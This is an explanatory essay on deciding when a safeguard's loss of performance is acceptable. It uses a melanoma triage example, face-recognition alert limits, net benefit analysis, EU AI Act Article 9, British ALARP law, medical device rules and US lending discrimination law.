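Suppose dermatologists have 250 appointments for every 1,000 people who use the triage tool. At the lower threshold, the tool finds 19 melanomas. That leaves 231 appointments for the 980 people without melanoma, so the tool can needlessly refer at most 23.6% of them. It actually refers 30%, so 63 of the people referred would have no appointment. The present threshold produces 214 referrals, which is within the limit. This is good evidence against lowering the threshold by so much, unless the clinics can add appointments or the provider can find a threshold in between.

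British police have a limit of this kind for live face recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises forces that, in most scenarios, false alerts should affect no more than one in 1,000 of the people who pass. It warns against concentrating on catching as many people on the watchlist as possible, because the number of false alerts could become unmanageable.

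The College bases the figure on "operational experience to date" and does not publish a calculation. It adds that the number of false alerts depends heavily on how many people the cameras scan. Suppose a team of officers can check 12 alerts an hour, and hardly anybody in the crowd is on the watchlist:

| People scanned per hour | False alerts per hour at 0.1% | Highest rate the team could handle |
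|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 12,000 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 40,000 | 40 | 0.03% |

Judged only by workload, a 0.1% limit is stricter than necessary on a quiet street and far too lax outside a stadium. A fixed percentage is easy to remember and check, but a force that wanted to know what a particular deployment requires would have to calculate it from the expected size of the crowd.

How long staff have to act can also set the required speed. The College wants an alert to arrive before the person has moved too far for officers to respond. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in ten seconds. A force could therefore measure how far away its officers can still find a person in a crowd, and use that distance to work out how long an additional check can take before the alert becomes useless.

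This method accounts for little of the harm to anyone except the staff. If a police force doubled its team, the officers could handle twice as many false alerts, but each one could still lead them to stop an innocent person. The College lets the senior officer responsible for each deployment decide how many false alerts are acceptable, and that officer also has an interest in catching suspects. Capacity also depends on budgets. A clinic with 250 appointments this year may have 320 next year, which would be enough for the triage tool's lower threshold.

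A limit on false alerts needs to be paired with a minimum rate of correct ones, because a camera system that never raised an alert would meet the 0.1% limit. The College tells forces to add officers or staff to the watchlist and count how often the system recognises them as they walk past, but it does not set a minimum recognition rate.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin proposed another approach in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which asks whether acting on a system's results is better than doing without it. A doctor first decides how likely a disease has to be before a referral becomes worthwhile. Call this probability *p*. A doctor who would refer up to 20 people to find one melanoma, but no more, has a *p* of 5%. The net benefit is then:

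net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, and *n* the number of people tested. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares p/(1 − p) to an exchange rate, because it converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. When p is 5%, the ratio is 1/19, so 19 needless referrals cancel out one melanoma found. At its present threshold, the triage tool scores 18 − 196/19, or 7.7 per 1,000 users, which is as good as finding 7.7 melanomas with no needless referrals.

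| Value of *p* | Present threshold | Lower threshold | Refer nobody | Refer everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17.0 | 17.5 | 0 | 15.1 |
| 2% | 14.0 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 0 | −31.6 |
| 7% | 3.2 | −3.1 | 0 | −53.8 |

At a *p* of 5%, the present threshold is better, but the tool would still be useful at the lower threshold, since 3.5 is better than nothing. The provider could reasonably prefer to keep the present setting, but it could not claim that the tool's purpose requires it.

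The value of *p* also gives the precision a tool needs. A tool is better than referring nobody as long as its precision, the share of referred people who have the disease, is higher than *p*. Precision at the lower threshold is 6.1%, so the tool is useful there only if *p* is below that. A *p* of 5% allows up to 19 needless referrals for each melanoma found, and at the lower threshold the tool makes between 15 and 16.

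The result depends heavily on *p*, which is partly a matter of preference. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from *L*, the harm of treating somebody who doesn't have the disease, and *P*, the benefit of treating somebody who does:

p = L / (L + P)

If finding a melanoma does 19 times as much good as a needless referral does harm, *p* is 1/20, or 5%. Medical evidence can sometimes largely determine *p*. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. For a patient whose risk is 10%, the benefit and the harm are both one percentage point, so treatment becomes worthwhile above 10%. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, *p* would fall to 5%.

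More often, doctors and patients have to judge what *p* should be. In prostate cancer, where a biopsy is painful and can cause a dangerous infection, Vickers and colleagues treat 20% as the highest reasonable value and think a value below 2% or 3% would be hard to justify. They consider such a low *p* plausible for a skin cancer biopsy, which is much safer. A referral for an examination is a smaller burden than a biopsy, so 5% may be too high for the triage tool. At 2% its two settings have nearly equal net benefit, and below about 1% the lower threshold is better. As with a non-inferiority margin, the provider should agree on a plausible range for *p* with dermatologists and patients before the test, and then report the net benefit across that range.

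The comparison with referring nobody is valid only if nobody would otherwise examine these people. Suppose their GPs would have caught 12 of the 20 melanomas and referred 100 people needlessly. At a *p* of 5%, the GPs' net benefit is 12 − 100/19, or 6.7. The present threshold still has a higher net benefit than the GPs, but the lower one doesn't. If the tool is meant to replace the GPs' examinations, the provider's objection to the lower threshold holds after all.

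Net benefit doesn't include the burden of using the system unless we subtract it. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people we would be willing to test with a perfect tool to find one case. If the answer is 200, we subtract 1/200, or 5 per 1,000, which would leave the triage tool with a net benefit of 2.7 per 1,000 at the present threshold and −1.5 at the lower one. Most people would probably accept thousands of tests if each took only a phone photograph, so the deduction would hardly matter. It could matter a great deal for a test that requires a blood sample or a day in hospital.

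Vickers and colleagues see little need for confidence intervals when choosing between reasonable options. For example, someone in a hurry should take the bus route with the shorter average time, even if the difference between the routes isn't statistically significant. This is sound advice for someone who must choose today, but a provider that can still collect more photographs should calculate the interval, because it shows whether more testing could change the choice.

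### Value judgements in the required level

All of these methods still require value judgements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four steps in assessing accuracy that involve such judgements: choosing the measures, balancing them against each other, collecting the data, and deciding what result is good enough.

The measure determines which errors count against a system. Precision, for example, does not count missed melanomas, so the triage tool could meet a precision requirement by referring only the few most obvious cases.

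Balancing several measures can hide a judgement inside a formula. Many developers combine precision and sensitivity into an F-score, with a setting called β that controls how much more sensitivity counts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that β affects the score in a non-linear way, so even somebody who knows which errors matter more will find it hard to choose the right value. The triage tool shows how misleading it can be:

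| Measure | Present threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| F-score, β = 1 | 15.4% | 11.4% |
| F-score, β = 2 | 30.6% | 24.2% |

If a developer sets β to 2, which it might believe favours caution, the F-score is still higher at the present threshold, and it stays higher there until β reaches almost 9. Net benefit stops favouring the present threshold when missing a melanoma is counted as 98 times as bad as making a needless referral, a ratio that a doctor or patient can at least think about. A developer that keeps the measures separate still has to make the same judgement when it sets a minimum for each.

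An assessment can detect errors affecting a group of people only if the test data include that group. Developers usually try to give the test set the same mix of people as the population, but matching sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once is difficult. A test set may have the right share of women and the right share of Black people, yet include almost no Black women. The score can also mislead if photographs of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test set. The tool may then do well because it was trained on other photographs of that patient, and its score will overstate how it performs on new patients.

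The final judgement is what counts as meeting the level. Suppose the triage tool must catch at least 85% of melanomas, and the provider tests it on 400:

| Group | Melanomas | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 380 | 350 | 92.1% |
| Darker skin | 20 | 12 | 60.0% |
| Everyone | 400 | 362 | 90.5% |

The tool passes overall but fails badly for people with darker skin. That group had only 20 cases, so its true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, but even the top of that range is below the 85% minimum. The provider has to decide whether the minimum applies to each group or only to the average, and whether the whole interval must reach it or only the measured result. IDx-DR's measured sensitivity met its 85% goal, although the lower end of its interval was below 85%.

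Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that no single measure or minimum could suit every high-risk system. They want providers to document the reasons for these decisions, so that an auditor can challenge them.

### When the methods give different answers

The methods can disagree even about a simple tool. In this invented comparison, the health service tolerates at most one missed melanoma per 1,000 users, and the other figures are those of the earlier examples, with a *p* of 5%:

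| Method | Required level, per 1,000 users | Present threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable failures | At most 1 melanoma missed | Fails (2) | Passes (1) |
| Comparison with GPs, melanomas only | At least 12 melanomas caught | Passes (18) | Passes (19) |
| Staff capacity | At most 250 referrals | Passes (214) | Fails (313) |
| Net benefit, if nobody examines these people now | Above 0 | Passes (7.7) | Passes (3.5) |
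| Net benefit, if the tool replaces GPs | Above 6.7 | Passes (7.7) | Fails (3.5) |

A provider that wanted to keep the current threshold could cite the number of appointments, and a patients' group that wanted the lower one could cite the limit on missed melanomas. Both would be correct, but each would leave out a requirement the other considers essential. Averaging the answers wouldn't help, because spare appointments don't make up for a missed cancer that the health service has said it won't tolerate.

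The intended purpose can rule out some of the methods. If the provider sells the tool to people who never see a GP, the comparison with GPs is irrelevant. If it sells the tool to a health service as a replacement for GP examinations, a net benefit just above zero isn't enough. If the limits on missed melanomas and on appointments both still apply, the tool fails at either threshold. The clinics would then have to find 63 more appointments per 1,000 users, or the provider would have to build a more accurate model.

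In that situation, the provider can't reject the lower threshold for putting the tool below its required level, because the tool is already below it. This may be common where failures can kill people. The National Academies committee finds that current machine-learning components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, because they rely on statistical assumptions that give too little weight to rare events. A developer whose system is below the required level with or without the safeguard should improve the system or narrow its purpose before deploying it.

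## What the law asks of a developer who rejects a safeguard

A developer can know how much performance a safeguard takes away, and how much the system needs, without knowing whether the law accepts that loss as a reason to leave a risk in place. The EU AI Act doesn't mention lost performance as an excuse. EU medical device law accepts it if patients would be worse off with the safeguard, and British safety law accepts it if the sacrifice is far out of proportion to the risk. In US lending, people dispute whether a fairer model that is slightly less accurate still counts as an alternative.

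### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 9*), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it can't eliminate, and inform the organisations that will use the system. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

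A provider would struggle to argue that a safeguard is not "technically" feasible just because it reduces performance. Lowering the triage tool's threshold, for example, means changing one number, which is feasible no matter how many needless referrals it causes. A provider could more plausibly call a safeguard infeasible if it stopped the system from working, as happened when two safety checks together made the agent abandon every action.

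Article 9(4) gives the provider a better argument. Under it, providers must consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems affect one another, so as to reduce risks more effectively while "achieving an appropriate balance" in meeting those requirements. One of them is the appropriate level of accuracy in Article 15. Suppose a system scores 92% and its purpose requires 85%. A safeguard that lowered the score to 88% would not conflict with Article 15, so the provider couldn't use that article to reject it. If the safeguard lowered the score to 83%, two legal duties would conflict, and the provider could reasonably look for a different safeguard. This reasoning is close to the two-part test in the Standard Intelligence guide.

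Even if the provider justifies rejecting a safeguard, it can sell the system only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the provider must find another safeguard, improve the model or narrow the system's purpose.

Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that design or technical information can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. This probably excludes only risks that a provider can't influence, such as a clinic's shortage of dermatologists. A provider might argue that it also excludes any risk if every remedy would ruin the system's performance. But the provider would then never have to judge whether that risk was acceptable, and the most dangerous systems could escape the rule because their risks were so hard to reduce.

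Article 9(8) requires a provider to test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose, so it has to set its minimum score before testing. If it announced that the purpose required 90% only after seeing the safeguard lower the score to 88%, it would have trouble showing that it had complied.

### Why the wording changed

The European Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The final Act does not contain that phrase, but some compliance guides still use it, including the Standard Intelligence guide, which has it in the title of one page.

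The phrase came from medical device law. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recounts that in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let device makers weigh the expense of reducing a risk. The standards body ISO then clarified that in Europe makers had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

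Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that AI providers would behave the same way. A provider can always add one more safeguard, so it has to stop somewhere, and a rule that forbids it to consider costs encourages it to hide its reasons for stopping. In practice, they expected providers to stop at the "state of the art", which may mean little more than what the large technology companies currently do. They cite Google, which announced in early 2023, under competitive pressure from OpenAI, that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in AI products.

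The Act was meant to require what is reasonable, as the law of negligence does. Courts in common-law countries consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For an AI safeguard, this last factor is the loss of performance. A speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent most road deaths, but nobody imposes one because it would make cars almost useless. The same reasoning can count against a developer. If a system offers little benefit, a modest risk may be unreasonable even after the developer has done everything possible to reduce it.

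Lawmakers adopted only part of this approach. The European Parliament had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and that any remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Article 9(5) keeps the first phrase almost unchanged but omits "reasonably" from the second. It also leaves out proposals to weigh risk measures against the system's benefits and to involve outside experts and affected groups in the judgement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would work only if other parts of the article softened it, and several of those parts are missing from the final text.

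### Competing readings of the final text

Some legal scholars think the new wording allows an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. On their reading, a provider must keep adding safeguards until the burden of the next one, including lost usefulness, would outweigh the harm it prevents. One version adds a second step, in which the provider weighs the remaining risk against the system's value to society. A risk that would be unacceptable in software that calculates bonuses could then be acceptable in a cancer detector. Supporters point out that Article 1 of the Act lists supporting innovation among the Act's aims.

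Other scholars read Article 9 as closer to the British rule, under which a provider may stop adding safeguards only when the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. A third group doubts that usefulness counts at all, because the Act sorts systems by their risks and hardly mentions their benefits. The failure of Parliament's amendment supports their view. But Article 9(4) mentions balance, and a provider could hardly achieve balance without considering how each measure affects the system. The most defensible position for a provider is that lost performance can affect the choice between safeguards but cannot by itself make a serious risk acceptable.

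The main objection to cost-benefit reasoning is that it puts a price on fundamental rights, which Article 9 protects alongside health and safety. Suppose a tool that screens job applications wrongly rejects 30 disabled people a year, and a safeguard would prevent this but take up 4,000 hours of recruiters' time. At €40 an hour, the safeguard would cost €160,000, or about €5,300 per person. A provider would reject it if it valued a fair hearing at €2,000, but adopt it at €10,000. No evidence supports either figure, and the people choosing the figure work for the company that would save money by rejecting the safeguard.

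Quantifying such harms can also make a weak judgement harder to challenge. A provider can choose the fairness measure on which its system scores best, and a regulator with less technical knowledge may mistake the precise result for an objective one.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept much of this objection. Even judges struggle to weigh rights against usefulness, and engineers have neither a judge's training nor a judge's authority. They reply that "as far as possible" still requires value judgements but hides them. They propose giving risk more weight than cost, resolving uncertainty in favour of caution, and involving regulators and the people affected. The first two measures would still leave a provider to decide what a rejected applicant has lost, so the argument depends heavily on the third, which the final article doesn't require.

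### Dates and unfinished standards

Article 9 doesn't yet bind providers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Regulators therefore can't enforce any of the competing readings before December 2027.

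The Omnibus clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market by then, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These systems come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. This could discourage some useful safeguards, because redesigning an old system to make it safer might bring it under those rules.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act existed. It covers quality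 management and applies from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The version that CEN and CENELEC circulated for comment in May, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex covers how to set these criteria when a system interferes with fundamental rights. The German public consultation on the draft closed on 11 November, according to the entry for it by DIN, the German standards body, *AI Risk Management* (2026).

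The accuracy standard is further behind. Older plans call it prEN 18229-2, but a July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) gives that number to a standard on transparency. Accuracy is now Part 4 of the series, prEN 18229-4, and the German project for it began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify how many melanomas a skin cancer tool may miss. Portail Qualité also lists a separate draft, prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision systems, which may help the tool's maker choose performance measures.

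To save time, the standards bodies will skip the final vote on a draft that does well in consultation. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say that comments on such a draft will go into the next version. Someone who objects to how prEN 18228 handles lost performance may therefore see the first version published unchanged. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

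### British law and gross disproportion

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. That sacrifice can be money, time or trouble, and it includes lost performance.

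The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in its mines. The court thought this was the wrong comparison, since some roads were more dangerous than others and the Board could have supported those. Developers make a similar mistake when they reject a filter because it would block too much on every subject, without testing one that covers only the dangerous subject.

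Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that, in at least some applications of the test, the permitted disproportion between the sacrifice and the benefit grows with the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, sets no fixed ratio. Its guidance mentions figures from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the sacrifice could be about two to ten times the benefit, depending on the risk and who faced it.

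Suppose a factory's robot already follows the separation rule, and the owner is considering adding a camera that would slow the robot further whenever someone is nearby. The camera would reduce the yearly chance of a serious injury from 2% to 0.2%. If the owner values such an injury at £500,000, the camera would prevent £9,000 of harm a year. The table shows how much output the owner would have to lose before they could reject the camera, assuming they can do so only if it costs more than three times the value of the harm it prevents.

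| Output lost per year | Loss divided by harm prevented | Ordinary cost-benefit test | Gross disproportion | "As far as possible", cost ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | 0.7 | Must add camera | Must add camera | Must add camera |
| £15,000 | 1.7 | May reject it | Must add camera | Must add camera |
| £90,000 | 10 | May reject it | May reject it | Must add camera |

An owner that lost £15,000 of output would have a sound business reason to reject the camera but no legal excuse. This is why Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested the British test as a compromise for the AI Act. The test lets a developer stop adding safeguards at some point, but not just because the loss is slightly larger than the benefit.

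HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to fall short of established good practice, so the owner couldn't use one to justify a zone smaller than the recognised robot standards require. New kinds of AI system often have no established good practice, so their developers must rely on risk estimates that may be little better than guesses. If the true chance of injury were 10% instead of 2%, and the camera still removed nine tenths of that risk, the harm prevented would be £45,000 and the owner would have to accept even the £90,000 loss.

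### The medical device rule

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation kept the requirement that manufacturers reduce risks "as far as possible", but defined the phrase to mean as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the 2021 draft of the AI Act borrowed the phrase without the definition.

The definition prevents a manufacturer from making a device safer by making it useless. Fraser and Bello y Villarino use ISO's guidance on electrosurgical units, which cut or seal tissue with electric current, as an example. Turning down the power lowers the risk of burns, but below a certain level the unit no longer works. The patient would still have an operation but benefit less from it, so the rule doesn't require the reduction.

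For the triage tool, the lower threshold improves the balance of benefit and risk if missing a melanoma is more than 98 times as bad for patients as a needless referral. The manufacturer then can't cite the performance loss as a reason to reject it. If missing a melanoma is only 49 times as bad, the lower threshold does more harm than good, and the manufacturer may keep the present one. The manufacturer's own preference for a higher accuracy score doesn't affect either conclusion.

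Under the British test, the manufacturer could count sales lost because clinics disliked the extra referrals. Under the device rule, the effect on patients matters, so extra referrals count if they lead to unnecessary biopsies or make people with melanoma wait longer for an appointment. An expensive safeguard might also harm patients by making the device unaffordable. ISO's guidance recognises this, but says economic practicability shouldn't be a reason to accept unnecessary risk.

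A device can fail to comply with device law even after its maker has reduced every risk as far as possible, because the remaining risks must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. The triage tool's provider would have to comply with both device law and the AI Act. It may combine the two risk management processes under Article 9(10) of the Act, but that article doesn't establish whether device law's explicit allowance for lost benefit also applies under the Act.

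### Less discriminatory alternatives in US lending

In US lending, the harm is discrimination and the safeguard is often a different model. A lender can disadvantage a group without intending to, for instance by using education data that correlate with race. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The traditional test has three steps. First, the complainant shows that the lender's practice disadvantages a protected group. The lender then shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need. Finally, the complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

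Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the test was traditionally whether other means could reasonably achieve the business need "as well". How much accuracy an alternative may lose depends on how "as well" is read. If an alternative must match the existing model exactly, few will qualify. A lender normally picks the model that scores best in its tests, and part of that model's lead is luck, so nearly every alternative will look slightly worse on the same data.

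Upstart, a company whose AI model helps banks decide whom to lend to, faced this problem after critics questioned its use of education data. In 2020 it agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model. The firm looked for versions that disadvantaged Black applicants less. When the review ended in 2024, the two sides still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. The arrangement was voluntary, so no court ruled on the question.

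A hypothetical example shows why they could disagree in good faith. Of 10,000 loans approved by a lender's current model, 500 default. With a fairer model, 510 would default. If the lender loses $8,000 on each extra default, the fairer model costs it $80,000. The measured difference in default rates is 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.7 if we treat the two sets of loans as separate samples.

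A civil rights lawyer could say the test shows no difference between the models. The lender could reply that its best estimate is still a loss of $80,000, and the true loss may be several times larger. More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle the argument. With a million loans for each model, the same 0.1-point difference would be statistically significant but would still mean ten extra defaults in every 10,000 loans. The lender has to say how large a loss would prevent it from meeting its business need, ideally before anyone builds the alternative. A lender that earns $4 million on these loans would find it hard to argue that losing $80,000, or 2% of that, would prevent it from meeting that need.

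The federal government has since sharply reduced its support for the test. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove the test from Regulation B. Agencies would find it harder to remove the test from mortgage lending, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Some states still enforce the test. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that included the effects of its automated lending model on Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2026, a lender that rejects a fairer model therefore faces more legal risk from state officials and private lawsuits than from federal regulators.

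### Who has to prove it

When the evidence about lost performance is weak, the result may depend on who has to produce it.

| Law | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider must show the authorities, on request, that the system meets the requirements, including acceptable residual risk |
| British health and safety law | The employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, even in a criminal trial |
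| EU medical device law | The manufacturer must show with clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks |
| US disparate-impact law | The complainant must prove the disparity and, once the lender has shown a business need, the better alternative |

In the small test of the retrained triage tool, the measured loss was one point, but the true effect could have been anything from a loss of nearly four points to a slight gain. A European provider couldn't use that test to prove that the safeguard reduces performance too much, so the uncertainty counts against the provider. In a US lending case, a complainant couldn't use the same figures to prove that the fairer model works as well as the old one, so there the uncertainty helps the lender.

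The British police reversed a stricter face-search threshold without publishing how many correct identifications they had lost because of it. They would also have struggled if they had carried the same burden as a British employer.

The American rule is especially hard on complainants because the lender has the model, the data and the engineers. Someone refused a loan can't train an alternative model without at least some of these, and usually has to sue to get access to any of them. Upstart's agreement mattered partly because it gave an outside firm that access without a lawsuit.

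The European rules place the burden on the provider, who has the evidence, but a regulator has to ask for it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that most providers of high-risk AI would certify their own systems. Medical devices are an exception, since an independent body has to approve most diagnostic software before sale. For other high-risk systems, the first outsider to read the provider's reasons for rejecting a safeguard may be someone investigating how a person was hurt.

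People who know that an accident happened, as investigators do, tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, so a reasonable decision to reject a safeguard can seem reckless afterward. Some scholars would therefore have courts examine how the provider made its decision rather than how things turned out, as courts often do with company directors. This would protect a provider that tested the safeguard properly and was unlucky. It could also protect one that wrote careful paperwork for a decision it had already made, unless the court also checked whether the evidence supported the decision.

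## Deciding whether the loss is worth it, and recording why

Even with good evidence that a safeguard would lower performance too much, a provider may be wrong to reject it, because another version might prevent the same harm with a smaller loss. Until the provider has looked for one, its evidence is a reason to reject only the design it tested.

### The trade-off frontier

The trade-off frontier, which economists call the Pareto frontier, is the set of designs that no known alternative beats. One design beats another if it is at least as good on both safety and performance and better on one of them. A developer whose system is on the frontier can make it safer only by giving up some performance. If the system is off the frontier, the developer can improve safety or performance without reducing the other.

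Suppose the triage tool's provider tries four ways to catch more melanomas, including the retraining on poor phone photographs described earlier. The figures are invented averages per 1,000 users, 20 of whom have melanoma.

| Version | Melanomas caught | Needless referrals | All referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present version | 18.0 | 196 | 214 |
| Lower threshold for everyone | 19.0 | 294 | 313 |
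| Threshold set to fill the clinics' 250 appointments | 18.5 | 231 | 250 |
| Lower threshold only for moles that users say have changed | 18.7 | 226 | 245 |
| Retrained model, present threshold | 19.0 | 206 | 225 |

The retrained model beats all three versions that change the threshold, so only it and the present version are on the frontier. With the retrained model, the provider can catch one more melanoma for about 10 more needless referrals instead of 98.

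Tuning would have helped even if retraining had failed. Lowering the threshold just far enough to fill the appointments adds 70 needless referrals for each extra melanoma caught, and lowering it the rest of the way adds 126. If those were the only options, a provider who considered a missed melanoma as bad as 90 needless referrals should adopt the smaller reduction but reject the full one. Lowering the threshold only for changed moles is better still, because it adds 43 needless referrals for each extra melanoma caught.

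*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) tests a similar way of limiting a safeguard, using 3,552 chatbot requests for which the more helpful of two answers was also the more harmful. A language model chose the more helpful answer, and a stricter rule took over in selected cases. On average, this balanced helpfulness and safety better than sending cases to the rule at random. The rule used the dataset's harm ratings for each answer. A real filter would have to estimate harm, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

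A company can also give vetted users wider access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", and security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking. According to the help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply for only one of the levels, and participants must generally let Anthropic retain their data. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) describes a similar programme, in which one level removes some of OpenAI's guardrails and the other gives access to models specialised in cybersecurity. As with the access programme for biologists, people who don't qualify still bear the full loss.

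Changing the model or how it is trained can change which combinations of safety and performance are possible. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tested defences against harmful requests on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The existing defences differed little in safety, and none matched the combinations of safety and helpfulness reached by two versions of a new training method. One version gave safe answers 92.9% of the time and scored 5.21 out of 10 for helpfulness, while the other scored 90.4% and 5.86. Choosing between these two versions would still mean trading safety against helpfulness, but a developer who had tested only the older defences would have overestimated the loss of helpfulness.

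*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safer agents were less helpful under every training method it tested. Training for safety and helpfulness together only moved the agents along the same trade-off between the two. Yet some of the models that supplied the training examples scored highly on both. One strategy that usually worked was to look up the relevant information and then offer the user clear options instead of acting. Better behaviour was therefore possible, but this training did not produce it. A developer who says that no better version exists should list the methods it tried.

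Nobody can try every design, so a developer also needs a reason to stop. In US discrimination law, a less discriminatory alternative counts only if somebody could find it with reasonable effort. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that two equally accurate models can select very different shares of a group. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a disparity was necessary. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, while the federal employment regulator has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough.

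*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the frontier without building a full-size rival model. An auditor trains as few as seven small models with different balances of accuracy and fairness, fits a formula to the results, and extrapolates to the size of the disputed model. The auditor needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data its developer used. If the disputed model is far from the frontier, its developer could probably have found a better one easily. So far, Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic data, for one measure of accuracy and one of fairness.

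### What rejecting the lower threshold implies

If the lower threshold were the only alternative, a provider who rejected it would accept one more missed melanoma to avoid 98 needless referrals. Judged by those two harms alone, that makes sense only if:

harm of a missed melanoma < 98 × harm of a needless referral

Offering the tool at all also implies a lower limit on how bad the provider considers a missed melanoma compared with a needless referral. At the present threshold, the tool makes about 11 needless referrals for each melanoma it finds. If nobody would otherwise examine these people, a provider who considers the tool worthwhile must think a missed melanoma is at least 11 times as bad. The present threshold therefore implies a ratio between 11 and 98, even if nobody at the company has discussed one. A provider who says only that the safeguard lowers accuracy by almost ten points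 avoids defending that ratio.

The figure of 98 is also an estimate. If the provider tested both thresholds on 400 melanomas and 2,000 harmless lesions, the 95% interval would run from about 67 to 173.

Doctors have published ratios for comparison. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) consider a biopsy worthwhile once the risk of melanoma reaches some level between 2% and 20%. A doctor who acts at 2% accepts 49 needless biopsies to find one melanoma, compared with four at 20%. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, uses a 3% risk for most urgent cancer referrals, or about 32 needless referrals for each cancer. It chose 3% after considering financial costs and clinical harms. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* explains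 the figure as a balance between missed cancers and overloaded clinics.

Patients may choose very differently. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked people to imagine a bowel scan that found one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened but raised more false alarms, each leading to a needless colonoscopy.

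| Whose judgement | Needless procedure | Number accepted per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Marchetti and colleagues | Skin biopsy | 4 to 49 |
| NICE | Urgent referral or investigation | About 32 |
| Professionals asked by Boone and colleagues (median) | Colonoscopy | 1,250 |
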